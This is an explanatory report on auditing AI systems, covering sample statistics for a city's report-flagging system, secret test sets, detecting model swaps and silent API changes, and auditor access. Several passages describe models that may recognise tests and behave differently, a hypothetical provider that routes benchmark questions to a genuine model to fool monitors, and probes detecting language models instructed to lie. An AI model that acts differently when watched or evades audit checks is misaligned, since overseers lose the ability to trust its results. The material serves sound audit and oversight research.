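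For a system that truly catches 80% of urgent reports, the standard error in the city's sample is about 2.3 points. If the city accepts a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting its presumption, it rejects only when the result is at least 1.645 standard errors, or 3.8 points, from 80%.

| Presumption | The city rejects it if measured sensitivity is |
|---|---|
| The system catches at least 80% | Below 76.2% |
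| The system catches less than 80% | Above 83.8% |

If the result falls between 76.2% and 83.8%, the city keeps whichever presumption it started with. If it presumes that the claim is true, then about one time in three it will fail to reject a system that really catches 75%. If it presumes that the claim is false, then nearly three times in ten it will fail to accept a system that really catches 85%. A larger sample would make both errors less likely.

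Cen and Alur compare the choice of presumption to the burden of proof in law. If an auditor presumes that a system complies, the provider has no incentive to hand over data, because a lack of evidence favours the provider. Presuming the opposite gives the provider a reason to cooperate. They criticise New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which requires a "statistically significant" bias audit but doesn't specify the presumption. A statistically significant result can only reject a presumption, so if the auditor presumes that a tool complies and it does, no amount of data will produce a significant result.

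The city presumes that the vendor's claim is false, because missing a gas leak is much worse than having dispatchers spend time reading reports. If it wanted to accuse the vendor of false advertising, it would have good reason to presume the claim is true. In both cases it has to assume that next year's reports will resemble last year's.

### Calculating and reporting the results

The city now matches the recorded flags to the labels.

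| Reports | In the year | Labelled | Urgent | Flagged | Sensitivity | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45,000 | 3,500 | 245 | 199 | 81% | 76–86% |
| Spanish | 5,000 | 1,500 | 105 | 63 | 60% | 51–69% |
| All, reweighted | 50,000 | 5,000 | 350 | 262 | 79% | 75–84% |

In the table, "flagged" covers only the urgent reports. Without reweighting, sensitivity would be 262 of 350, or 75%. This is below 76.2%, so a city that presumed the claim was true would have wrongly rejected it.

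The reweighted 79% neither proves nor disproves the vendor's claim, so dispatchers will have to keep reading unflagged reports. The result for Spanish is much clearer, because its whole range is below 80%. The city should have a dispatcher read every Spanish report straight away, about 14 a day. The system also flagged 163 English and 70 Spanish reports that were not urgent. After reweighting, the estimate is about 5,100 flags a year, of which 54% are correct, give or take about 5 points.

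NIST's *New Report* distinguishes two measures that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the questions in a test, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The city wants the second measure because next year's reports will be different. Its ranges therefore have to allow for the chance that another sample would have been easier or harder. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence for a difference in generalised accuracy is weak.

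A language model may also give different answers to the same question. NIST compared two sets of questions, one on reading simple tables and the other on whether arguments were logically valid. A group of models averaged about 83% on each set, but they answered each table question more consistently from one attempt to the next than each logic question. Repeated runs show this variation and make the estimate more precise, but the city has only one recorded flag per report.

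Tests that run the system afresh need rules for failed and repeated attempts. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, recommend deciding in advance how many retries to allow, how to score a timeout, and how to combine repeated runs. Otherwise, an auditor could keep retrying until the system answered correctly. The International Network says tasks should also resemble real use in format and difficulty.

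### Keeping the test items secret

Six months later, the vendor offers a new version, and the city wants to test it before switching. The new version has no recorded flags, so the city has to send it reports for which the city already knows the correct labels. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that testing through a vendor's programming interface gives the vendor every item in plain text.

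*Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) argues that sending a test item to a vendor's model just once compromises that item for all models from the vendor and its affiliates, unless the vendor guarantees not to train on it. The paper assumes that everyone wants to keep test data out of training, so its warning covers accidental contamination by honest vendors. Even if the city withholds its labels, the vendor's staff could read the reports and label them themselves.

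*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) requires that an independent party have sole custody of what it calls a golden sample and never release the items, even after the test. It warns that returning a score after each submission gradually weakens the secrecy because developers can use the scores to infer what the sample contains, which is how Blum and Hardt's attack on leaderboards worked.

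The city has several options.

| Arrangement | What the vendor receives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Run the system on the auditor's machines | Nothing | Vendors may refuse to hand over the system |
| No-retention terms | Every item, temporarily | The auditor cannot easily check that the vendor complies |
| Sealed computing environment | Nothing, if the safeguards work | Complicated to set up |
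| Fresh items for each round | Every item, but only once | New labels for every test |
| Replace some items each round | Some items more than once | Exposed items may inflate later scores |

Running the system on the auditor's machines protects the test items best, but the vendor must then trust the auditor. The test of eye-screening software on veterans' images was run this way, on computers that stayed offline. *TRUCE* (2024) notes that when the owner of a private test runs a model itself, others have to trust the owner to run it correctly. Vendors of the most capable models rarely agree to this arrangement. Trask and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had received such a model's unencrypted parameters to keep a test secret.

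Under no-retention terms, the vendor promises not to train on the items and to delete them after processing. This is cheap and may be enough for a city that trusts its vendor. But Trask and colleagues warn that such terms can fail to prevent accidental leaks. The rules of *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computer screens, forbid using its private items if the vendor can't give an adequate guarantee. The organisers also record the model's name and version, the submission time, and any retries or failures, none of which reveals the test items.

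Trask and colleagues tried a technical alternative called a secure enclave. This is a protected area of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the company operating the machine cannot read it. The test works as follows:

1. One party starts the enclave on a rented machine.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software running inside, and both parties check that it is what they agreed on.
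3. The vendor sends in its model and the auditor sends in the test items, both encrypted.
4. After both parties approve the code, the enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed results.
5. The enclave shuts down and its encryption keys disappear.

In the pilot, the researchers ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on safety prompts that no model had processed before. The prompts came from AILuminate, a test by the industry group MLCommons, and staff at AVERI, a non-profit auditing institute, scored the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute also ran its own private prompts on the model. The researchers expected the encryption to add less than 5% to the computing work, and found that legal agreements and code review were the main burden.

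The pilot's protection was incomplete. An enclave is secure only if the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude, and here the cloud provider, Google, was also the vendor. AVERI knowingly accepted that some of Google's code was not open to inspection. Google's own services also verified the fingerprint. The pilot shows that two organisations can run such a test, but an auditor who distrusted Google would need a different cloud provider and code it could inspect. Few cities could manage this alone, so enclaves currently suit national testing bodies better.

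The simplest choice for the city is to label fresh reports for each round, though this takes another 167 hours of reading. The vendor sees the reports only after it has settled on the version to be tested, and the city never uses them again.

Wohnig and colleagues propose a cheaper compromise. PeerBench, their design for a shared testing service, would replace a fixed share of the questions every round and release the retired ones for research, but never use them for new scores. Mixing old and new items also helps detect contamination, because a system that does much better on the old ones may have learned them. With 123 urgent reports in each half, however, chance could produce a gap of about 10 points, so the city would notice only severe contamination. Any item that becomes public should be removed immediately, because models may memorise it, as *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* showed with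 Baidu's base model.

Repeated testing causes statistical problems even if nothing leaks. Cen and Alur warn that reusing data across audits invalidates the usual statistical guarantees. Fresh samples solve that problem, but false alarms still accumulate. If the city presumes compliance and tests a sound system every month with a 5% tolerance for false alarms, the chance of at least one in a year can reach 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. The city should therefore set a lower tolerance for each test or confirm a failure on a second sample before acting.

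### The dispute over secret samples

Vendors object that a secret sample may contain errors that nobody outside can find or challenge. Such errors can change which product looks best. Cruz and Aji describe a corrected version of GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B got the same number of problems wrong on the original, but Llama got eight times as many wrong as Claude on the corrected version. Outsiders could find the errors in GSM8k because it was public, whereas a secret test depends on its owner to look for them.

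Some questions in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test whose problems are mostly secret, had faults that its creator, Epoch AI, found in an internal review and corrected, according to *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026). Epoch AI also did not disclose that OpenAI had funded the test until after OpenAI announced its own score on it. Wohnig and colleagues complain that private tests give their owners sole control over the questions and scoring, and that AI testing has no appeals process like those for important human exams.

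These are good reasons to let vendors examine the items after the test, but not before it. Cruz and Aji propose a sealed exam, in which the organisers publish the rules in advance and keep the questions secret until every developer has submitted a fixed version of its model. They also publish a digital fingerprint of the encrypted questions, which would no longer match if anyone changed the questions later. After scoring, they release the questions and the scoring code. If someone finds a scoring bug, the organisers disclose it, fix it and rerun every entry.

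The city could do much the same, but it can't publish reports that contain residents' names and addresses. It could instead show the reports to the vendor under a confidentiality agreement and use new ones next time. Permanent secrecy makes more sense where labels are too expensive for the auditor to replace. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* describes the cost of collecting and labelling golden samples as their main problem, and adds that labels nobody else can see may do nothing to build trust.

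A practice set can settle some disputes before the test. The city might give the vendor its labelling guide and 200 labelled reports from outside the sample. The vendor could then object to the rule for broken traffic lights before it knew whether that rule would raise or lower its score. Practice items also show developers what to prepare for, and Cruz and Aji warn that developers may tune a model to the task even though the real questions stay secret.

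A neutral custodian can hold the test items so that neither side controls them. NIST (2026) offers this service in its new testing programme and promises to publish measures of uncertainty with the scores. According to NIST's *FAQs*, it will protect the data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 initial trials on controlling quantum devices, 10,000 on human genome data and 3,000 on recognising public safety events in images. NIST cautions that results on these tasks may not carry over to new data, so a good score there would be little evidence of how well a system would handle the city's own reports. A custodian can't guarantee correct labels, but it has less reason than a vendor or a customer to defend wrong ones.

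The vendor should also have a right to dispute labels after the test, but it will challenge only the cases that count against it. The system missed 46 of the 245 urgent English reports. Suppose the vendor challenges all 46, and a panel decides that 10 were not urgent after all. Sensitivity rises from 81% to 85% (199 of 235). But if the same proportion of the 199 flagged reports were also wrongly labelled, another 43 should be removed, which brings sensitivity back to 81% (156 of 192). The panel should therefore reread a random selection of the reports the system got right along with the disputed ones, without knowing which are which. If the error rate is the same in both groups, correcting the labels will leave sensitivity roughly unchanged.

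### The Carnegie Mellon prototype

The city's test shows that the system misses many Spanish reports, but it doesn't show why, or who was responsible for noticing. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a process at Carnegie Mellon University for examining both a system's results and how people built and manage it. They call this assurance rather than auditing because the process can begin before a system exists and is meant to improve the system.

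The assessor first identifies the people responsible for the system, those who use it and those it affects. A chart shows what each group should do at each stage, from deciding whether the system is needed to monitoring it in use. The assessor then interviews these people and collects data, code and documents. The scoring guide is called a maturity matrix and has separate grades for the process and the outcome at each stage, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The final report includes an overall grade and recommended improvements. The lowest overall grade means the assessor did not get enough access to judge.

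Kim and colleagues tried the process on two real systems. The first was a large company's discontinued tool for tagging business documents. The researchers interviewed four employees, one of whom described pressure from the business to show that it was doing something with AI. The company had gone ahead with little evidence that the project was technically feasible. Another employee said the team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for". The second system was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still being tested. One of the staff who would use it wanted to know how it affected people seeking housing but had no way to find out.

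The researchers also interviewed six experts, who mostly found the process comprehensive and easy to learn. One thought it was too general, and another said it was less suitable for general-purpose AI. A third expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment.

The trials uncovered management problems that a performance test would have missed, but they are weak evidence that the process works. Members of the research team carried out both trials. They had used interviews about the document tool to design the scoring guide, so applying the guide to that tool was not an independent test. The housing trial was better in this respect because the guide already existed. PricewaterhouseCoopers, which sells assurance services, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the work.

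The researchers did not collect the system's data, documentation or performance figures in either trial. So they tested the interviews but not the part of the process that judges results, and nobody yet knows whether a system with good grades also makes fewer mistakes.

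## How can an auditor tell that the tested system is the one in use?

An audit result describes one version of a system with one set of settings. The city in the last example measured a sensitivity of 79%, but that figure applies only to the version that flagged reports during the test year. If the vendor has since changed the system, the city no longer has the product it tested. An audit of the vendor's latest version may also not describe the city's system, if the vendor has released a better version and the city still runs the old one. Many hospitals were in this second position after Epic replaced its first sepsis model.

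If the system runs on the deployer's own computers, the auditor can easily check by comparing a digital fingerprint of the installed files with that of the tested copy. But many language models run on servers owned by the vendor or a hosting company. The auditor then usually has only black-box access and has to work out from the outputs whether the system has changed.

### How a system changes after a test

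Parties other than the vendor can also change a product. In the city's case, this could happen in at least six ways.

| What changes | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the model's trained parameters) | The vendor retrains the model on newer reports | Vendor |
| System prompt (the model's standing instructions) | A new line excludes broken traffic lights | Vendor or city |
| Filters | A filter for abusive language blocks an angry report of a gas leak | Vendor or hosting company |
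| Retrieval sources | The list of chemical sites that the model consults goes out of date | City |
| Threshold | A manager raises it to reduce false alarms | City |
| Hosting | The company running the model compresses it to save money | Hosting company |

The usual form of compression is quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer digits. The model then needs less memory and often runs faster, but its answers change slightly.

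*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes several incidents from 2025. Three times, rogue employees or bad updates altered the live system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure went unidentified for weeks while they made Claude's answers worse, and at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Pinning the model version would not have prevented these problems, because they arose in the system around the model.

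### The Llama 4 entry on Chatbot Arena

Sometimes the tested version is not the one released to the public. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), which announced the Llama 4 models in April 2025, reported a Chatbot Arena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of a model called Maverick, enough for second place on the leaderboard. The version of Maverick that people could download was different, and it ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it a few days later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The drop of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models on the leaderboard have nearly equal scores.

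LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the original score. The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and said it was changing its own policies.

Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in its entry's name. But nothing told readers that the result did not apply to the model they could download. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets and said people were seeing uneven quality because hosting services had not finished setting up the models. Setup problems could explain poor results elsewhere, but not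 the whole gap on Chatbot Arena, where Meta had entered a different model. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder.

### Resellers that supply a different model

A buyer may also pay for one model and receive another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, and 187 academic papers that had used them. Customers turn to these services because official access is expensive or unavailable in their country.

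The researchers then tested 24 endpoints from three popular resellers. An endpoint is an address at which a company serves a particular model. They sent each endpoint carefully chosen questions and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven failed. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service but about 37% through the resellers.

Zhang and colleagues treat a match with a different model as supporting evidence of a swap, not proof, and they do not extend their results to the other 14 services. Still, an auditor who tested a model through one of these resellers could easily have published an error rate for the wrong product.

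### Detecting a swap from the outputs

A model's answer when asked what it is provides only weak evidence of which model is running. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that models could usually name their family or developer but got their size or level of compression right less than 5% of the time. A provider can also add a system prompt that gives the model a false name.

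To tell whether the tested system is the one in use, an auditor has to compare how often different answers occur, because single answers can differ even when the model is the same. Researchers sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of the same models, with randomness turned off. The answers never matched exactly, partly because the computers did the calculations slightly differently.

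Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this. The auditor collects one set of answers from a trusted copy of the model and another from the service under test, and then calculates

D = S(copy, copy) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(copy, service)

S is the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt, drawn from the sources in brackets. Similarity is the number of positions at which both answers have the same character. D, which statisticians call the maximum mean discrepancy, is close to zero if the two sources behave alike.

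For example, suppose the trusted copy answers a question "red" half the time and "blue" half the time, while the service always answers "red". For simplicity, a pair of answers scores 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The average score is 0.5 for two answers from the copy, 1 for two from the service, and 0.5 for one from each, so D is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the service also gave each answer half the time, D would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.

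Some difference will arise by chance, so the auditor needs to know how large a D to expect from identical models. The auditor can estimate this by repeatedly shuffling all the answers, dividing them into two new groups and recalculating D. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a D at least as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the service differs from the copy.

In simulations with 250 answers from each side (ten to each of 25 prompts), the test detected compressed or otherwise altered models 77.4% of the time, the median across the alterations. It detected fp16, a mild form of compression, much less often. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per test. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed and all of Together AI's passed. Liang is a co-founder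 of Together AI, though the researchers did not share the work with any provider before publication.

A failed test means the answers are different, but they may not be worse. On a set of programming problems, the size of D explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps between services. An auditor who finds a difference still has to measure its effect on the deployer's own cases.

### Known failures of these tests

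A provider can avoid detection by using a different model for only some of the answers. Cai and colleagues tried Gao's test on a mixture in which 20% of the answers came from a compressed model and the rest from the original. The test detected the mixture about 5% of the time, no more often than it would wrongly flag an honest provider. The test can also raise false alarms, because two honest companies may run the same model with different software.

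*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The auditor also generates answers to the same prompt on a local copy of the model, typically 100 according to *DiFR* (2025), and ranks the service's answer among them by how likely the model was to produce it. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so too many ranks near one end over many prompts suggest a different model. The researchers did not try the test against a provider that knew the method and could route suspicious prompts to the genuine model.

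*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with both partial swaps and honest differences in settings. It works as follows:

1. Use a local copy of the claimed model to calculate how surprising each of the service's answers is.
2. Adjust the copy's temperature, a setting that controls randomness, until the batch as a whole is about as surprising as expected. This removes most of the effect of honest differences in settings.
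3. Count the answers that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected.
4. Report a swap if the count is higher than honest settings would normally produce.

The researchers tried this on 26 endpoints that they had classed as honest, using 200 requests per test at a cost of less than $0.16. No endpoint had a false alarm rate above 6.9%. They also simulated providers that replaced 10% of answers with a cheaper model's. The method caught at least 69% of these swaps in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. When the researchers recalibrated the two older tests to tolerate the same honest differences, neither detected any of the 10% swaps it was tested on.

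The three weaker results all involved the previous release of the same model, with detection rates of 42%, 33% and 0%. In the combination with the 0% rate, detection reached only 7% even when the old release supplied a quarter of the answers. So *API-TAIL* is good at detecting a different model but unreliable at detecting an outdated version of the right one, which is what an auditor checking whether the model is current most needs to find.

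The rank-based test and *API-TAIL* also require the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish for their leading models. For these models, an auditor can compare a reseller with the official service, but has no trusted copy to check the official service against.

The secure enclaves described earlier would solve this problem, because the chip signs a fingerprint of the software and model inside. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model in one and found that it processed text about 3% more slowly when handling 64 requests at once. That slowdown is modest, but the provider has to agree to the arrangement.

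### Watching for silent changes

Without a trusted copy, an auditor can still compare a service with its own past behaviour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) did this by sending the letter "x" and asking for one token, a word or part of a word. Some services also return the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These vary a little between requests, so the method compares their averages before and after a given time. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking an endpoint every hour would cost $0.14 a year.

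The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Almost all the changes affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. None of the four providers the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes confirmed a specific one. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. At least one change was probably superficial. The method works only on services that return probabilities, which were 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models.

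The later method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* needs only the text of the answers. It searches for short prompts for which two or more words are almost equally likely to begin the model's answer. A tiny change to the model can make the answer always begin with the same one of those words. Each check uses five such prompts and three answers to each.

The test needs several prompts because answers to a single prompt can easily agree by chance. In a simplified case where a model is evenly split between two words, three answers to the same prompt will all match 25% of the time. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. An auditor checking every hour would still see eight or nine such coincidences a year, so it makes sense to wait and see whether a change lasts.

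Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes that persisted for at least four days. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model with about twice as many parameters. Customers who did not read the notice could have kept using the old name without knowing that the model had changed.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Requests to the service | Main known weakness |
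|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Answers from a trusted copy | 250 | Misses partial swaps |
| Rank-based test | A local copy of the model | One per prompt | Untried against a provider that knows the method |
| *API-TAIL* | A local copy of the model | 200 | Often misses the previous release |
| Log probability tracking | A service that returns probabilities | One an hour | Most services do not return them |
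| Evenly split prompts | Ordinary access | 15 per check | No suitable prompts on about a fifth of endpoints |

The last two methods use few enough resources to run all the time, but neither can distinguish an improvement from a fault. Deployers can best use them to decide when to repeat the full test.

### Retesting after an update

Suppose an auditor tests a system on 500 cases, the vendor updates it, and the auditor runs the new version on the same cases. The update makes 30 right answers wrong and 15 wrong answers right.

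| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 395 | 30 | 425 |
| Old version wrong | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| Total | 410 | 90 | 500 |

Accuracy falls from 85% to 82%. To judge whether chance could explain the 3-point drop, the auditor can use McNemar's test, which considers only the 45 cases on which one version was right and the other wrong. If the two versions were equally good, about half of these cases would go each way. The test statistic is

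(30 − 15)² / (30 + 15) = 225 / 45 = 5.0

Two equally good versions would produce a statistic at least this large about 3% of the time (p ≈ 0.03), so the update probably made the system worse on cases like these. The size of the drop is less certain, with a 95% range of about 0.4 to 5.6 points.

Testing both versions on the same cases makes the comparison much more sensitive. If the auditor had tested each version on a different set of 500 cases and found the same 85% and 82%, the p-value would have been about 0.20, because one set might have been harder. The auditor therefore needs to keep the system's answer to every case, since the old version may no longer be available and the auditor cannot run McNemar's test on total scores alone.

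A stable score can hide large changes. If an update made 100 right answers wrong and 100 wrong answers right, accuracy would stay the same and McNemar's statistic would be zero. But a dispatcher who had learned which kinds of report the old version missed would now be checking the wrong ones. The auditor should look at which answers changed as well as how many. Running the same version of a language model twice also helps, by showing how many answers change without an update.

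The scoring has to stay the same too. The Decoder reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis raised its score for Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model in the same family as Maverick, from 36 to 43 after it began accepting multiple-choice answers in a different format. An auditor who changed the scoring between two tests could mistake such a jump for an improvement in the system.

Old cases become less useful over time. If the vendor received them during the first test, a drop in accuracy would still be convincing, but an improvement might come from contamination. The cases a system receives also change because users adapt to it, as Vadlamani and colleagues point out. Residents might learn that the word "danger" brings a faster response and add it to pothole reports. The auditor needs old cases to isolate the effect of an update and fresh ones to measure how well the system works now.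 The contract can require the vendor to notify the deployer of an update and provide a way to go back to the old version if the retest goes badly.

### Systems that recognise a test

Even if the tested version is the one in use, it may behave differently during the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, had software that recognised the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The deception became public in 2015, after researchers had fitted measuring equipment to cars and driven them on ordinary roads.

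An AI provider could do something similar without changing the model. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises questions from public tests and sends them to the genuine model, but sends all other questions to a cheaper one. They present this as a possible attack and do not claim to have caught a company doing it. The attack would defeat any audit that relied on well-known questions, and could defeat a monitor that always sent the same letter.

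Language models may also detect that they are being tested. In 2026, developers reported signs of this in system cards, the documents they publish about new models' abilities and risks. Test questions can be tidier than real ones, or describe situations that seem contrived. A model that detects a test may behave as it would in ordinary use, but the auditor can't assume so. The problem matters most for tests of conduct, such as whether a model follows safety rules when nobody seems to be checking. It is much less likely to affect a simple prediction tool, such as a sepsis score calculated from a fixed list of measurements.

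The auditor can test the system under conditions close to normal use, as the road tests did with the Volkswagen cars. The auditor draws test items from requests that users actually send and keeps their spelling mistakes and missing details. The items should go through the deployer's normal account, at the usual pace and mixed with other requests, because 500 requests in ten minutes from an unfamiliar account would look like a test. It is better still to score answers the system has already given in ordinary use, as the city did with its recorded flags. Those flags came from whatever version was running at the time, and there was no test for the system to detect.

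Real traffic contains few examples of rare events. A city may receive only one or two reports of a chemical leak in a year, and a company may never see a user try a particular kind of misuse. An auditor who wants to test such cases has to write them, and should make them as much like real requests as possible. Good results on invented cases are weaker evidence than good results on real ones, because the model may have recognised the invented cases as a test.

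## What access and independence does an auditor need?

An auditor can usually measure how often a system is wrong from its outputs alone. Finding out why it is wrong, or whether the vendor trained it on the test cases, requires more access than most vendors like to give. Vendors that do give this access often choose the auditor and set the terms, so auditors with the most access may also be the most dependent on the vendor.

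### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. The table applies them to the city's system for flagging urgent reports.

| Access | What the auditor sees | What it adds to the city's test |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The flag on each report | Error rates at the current threshold |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the score behind each flag | The AUROC, and error rates at other thresholds |
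| White-box | The whole model, including its weights | A search for hidden faults, and a check on which model is running |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, training data, code, logs and the vendor's own test results | Checks for contamination and updates, and clues to the causes of errors |

A vendor can grant outside-the-box access without exposing the model, and this access may be more useful to a deployer than the weights. For example, the city could use a dated log of updates to check whether all its recorded flags came from the same version.

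### The case against relying on outputs

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who see only outputs will miss serious problems. A system can receive far more inputs than anyone could test, and rare failures seldom turn up in a sample. Held-out samples have the same limit. By the rule of three, an auditor who finds no failures in 300 independent, randomly drawn cases can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

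Outputs also don't show which part of a system failed. If the city's system ignores a report of a gas leak, the model may have misjudged it, or a filter may have blocked it before it reached the model. A vendor that knows the test cases can also fix the system's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

An auditor with the model's weights can run stronger tests. The auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the system fail. Researchers have found such inputs on openly available models and then used them successfully against GPT-4 and Claude 2. The auditor can also retrain a copy of the model on a few examples to see whether harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove come back.

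A model's internals can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. An auditor might suspect that a chatbot changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With outputs alone, the auditor can only collect examples and look for signs of pandering. Showing that the model's internal calculations contain no trace of the user's politics would be much stronger evidence that it treats both groups alike. Casper and colleagues concede that methods for reading internals are still imperfect.

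Three of the paper's researchers worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models and would benefit from wider access. The paper's technical points do not depend on that interest, but most of them concern dangerous or hidden behaviour. Its comparison of techniques lists scoring a system on a test set as something black-box access already allows.

### The vendors' case for limits

Vendors worry about trade secrets, privacy and copying. A rival that obtained a model's weights could run the product without having paid to develop it. Training data may contain customers' personal records, and Cen and Alur note that even EU regulators may handle such data only as far as is necessary and proportionate.

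Limiting auditors to outputs does not remove the risk of copying, because people can use an ordinary API to extract training data or train a cheaper imitation of a model (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). However, paying customers already have that access, so giving it to an auditor adds little risk.

In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google argued that there would "always be better methods" than source code access for verifying a system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google's argument is reasonable for performance, because an auditor can't determine an error rate by reading source code, but testing outputs is a poor way to find a rare fault or a contaminated training set.

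Cen and Alur propose black-box access as the minimum for every audit. They argue that outputs are more conclusive than other kinds of evidence because they undoubtedly come from the system. The same test also works on different products, keeps working after the vendor changes the model, and costs little enough to repeat. They accept that outputs cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

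Both papers would base the amount of further access on the audit's purpose, so they disagree less than they seem to. A deployer can measure the error rate on its own cases with black-box access if it has enough labelled cases and knows which version of the system it tested.

### An experiment on access, queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues measured how much each kind of resource helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job, and varied how much of the target model a probe could see, how many queries it could use, and its size, which stood in for computing power. Access ranged from the model's final answer, through the score or probabilities behind it, to its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output.

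| Simulated audit | Systems under audit | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
| Catching manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to scores and hidden layers |
| Detecting lies | Four language models | Access to one hidden layer |

The fairness gap was the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Each probe estimated this gap from between 4 and 100 queries and the classifier's responses. For all but the smallest probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, but more access by only 0.01 to 0.03.

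This makes sense because the gap depends only on outputs. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 50% of men and 40% of women. With 50 queries for each group, the standard error of the gap is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 50) = 0.099, or about 10 percentage points, which is as large as the gap. With 5,000 queries for each group, the standard error falls to 1 point. Sensitivity is also an average of outputs, so the city would probably learn more about it from another 1,000 labelled reports than from the model's weights.

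In the audit for manipulated answers, a simulated developer sometimes replied to a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the prediction but keep the model's confidence about the same. Probes given only the yes-or-no prediction had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of their size or the number of queries. On average, access to the score behind the prediction added 0.08 to the AUROC, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05.

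These gains brought the average AUROC to about 0.69, so full access helped but did not make detection reliable at every budget. The simulated developer also handed over real internal values from the other input. A developer more determined to cheat might invent those values, but the researchers did not simulate this.

The lie-detection audit used models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models were told either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a reply counted as a lie only if the model could otherwise answer correctly. Probes trained on 3,000 replies without access to the models' hidden layers had an average AUROC of 0.90. With access to only the hidden layer nearest the output, probes reached 0.92 when trained on 100 replies and 0.98 when trained on 3,000. Access to each additional layer added 0.01 or less.

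The value of access also depended on the model. Probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model. A law that required the same access for every product could therefore give an auditor more access than it needs to one vendor's product and too little to another's.

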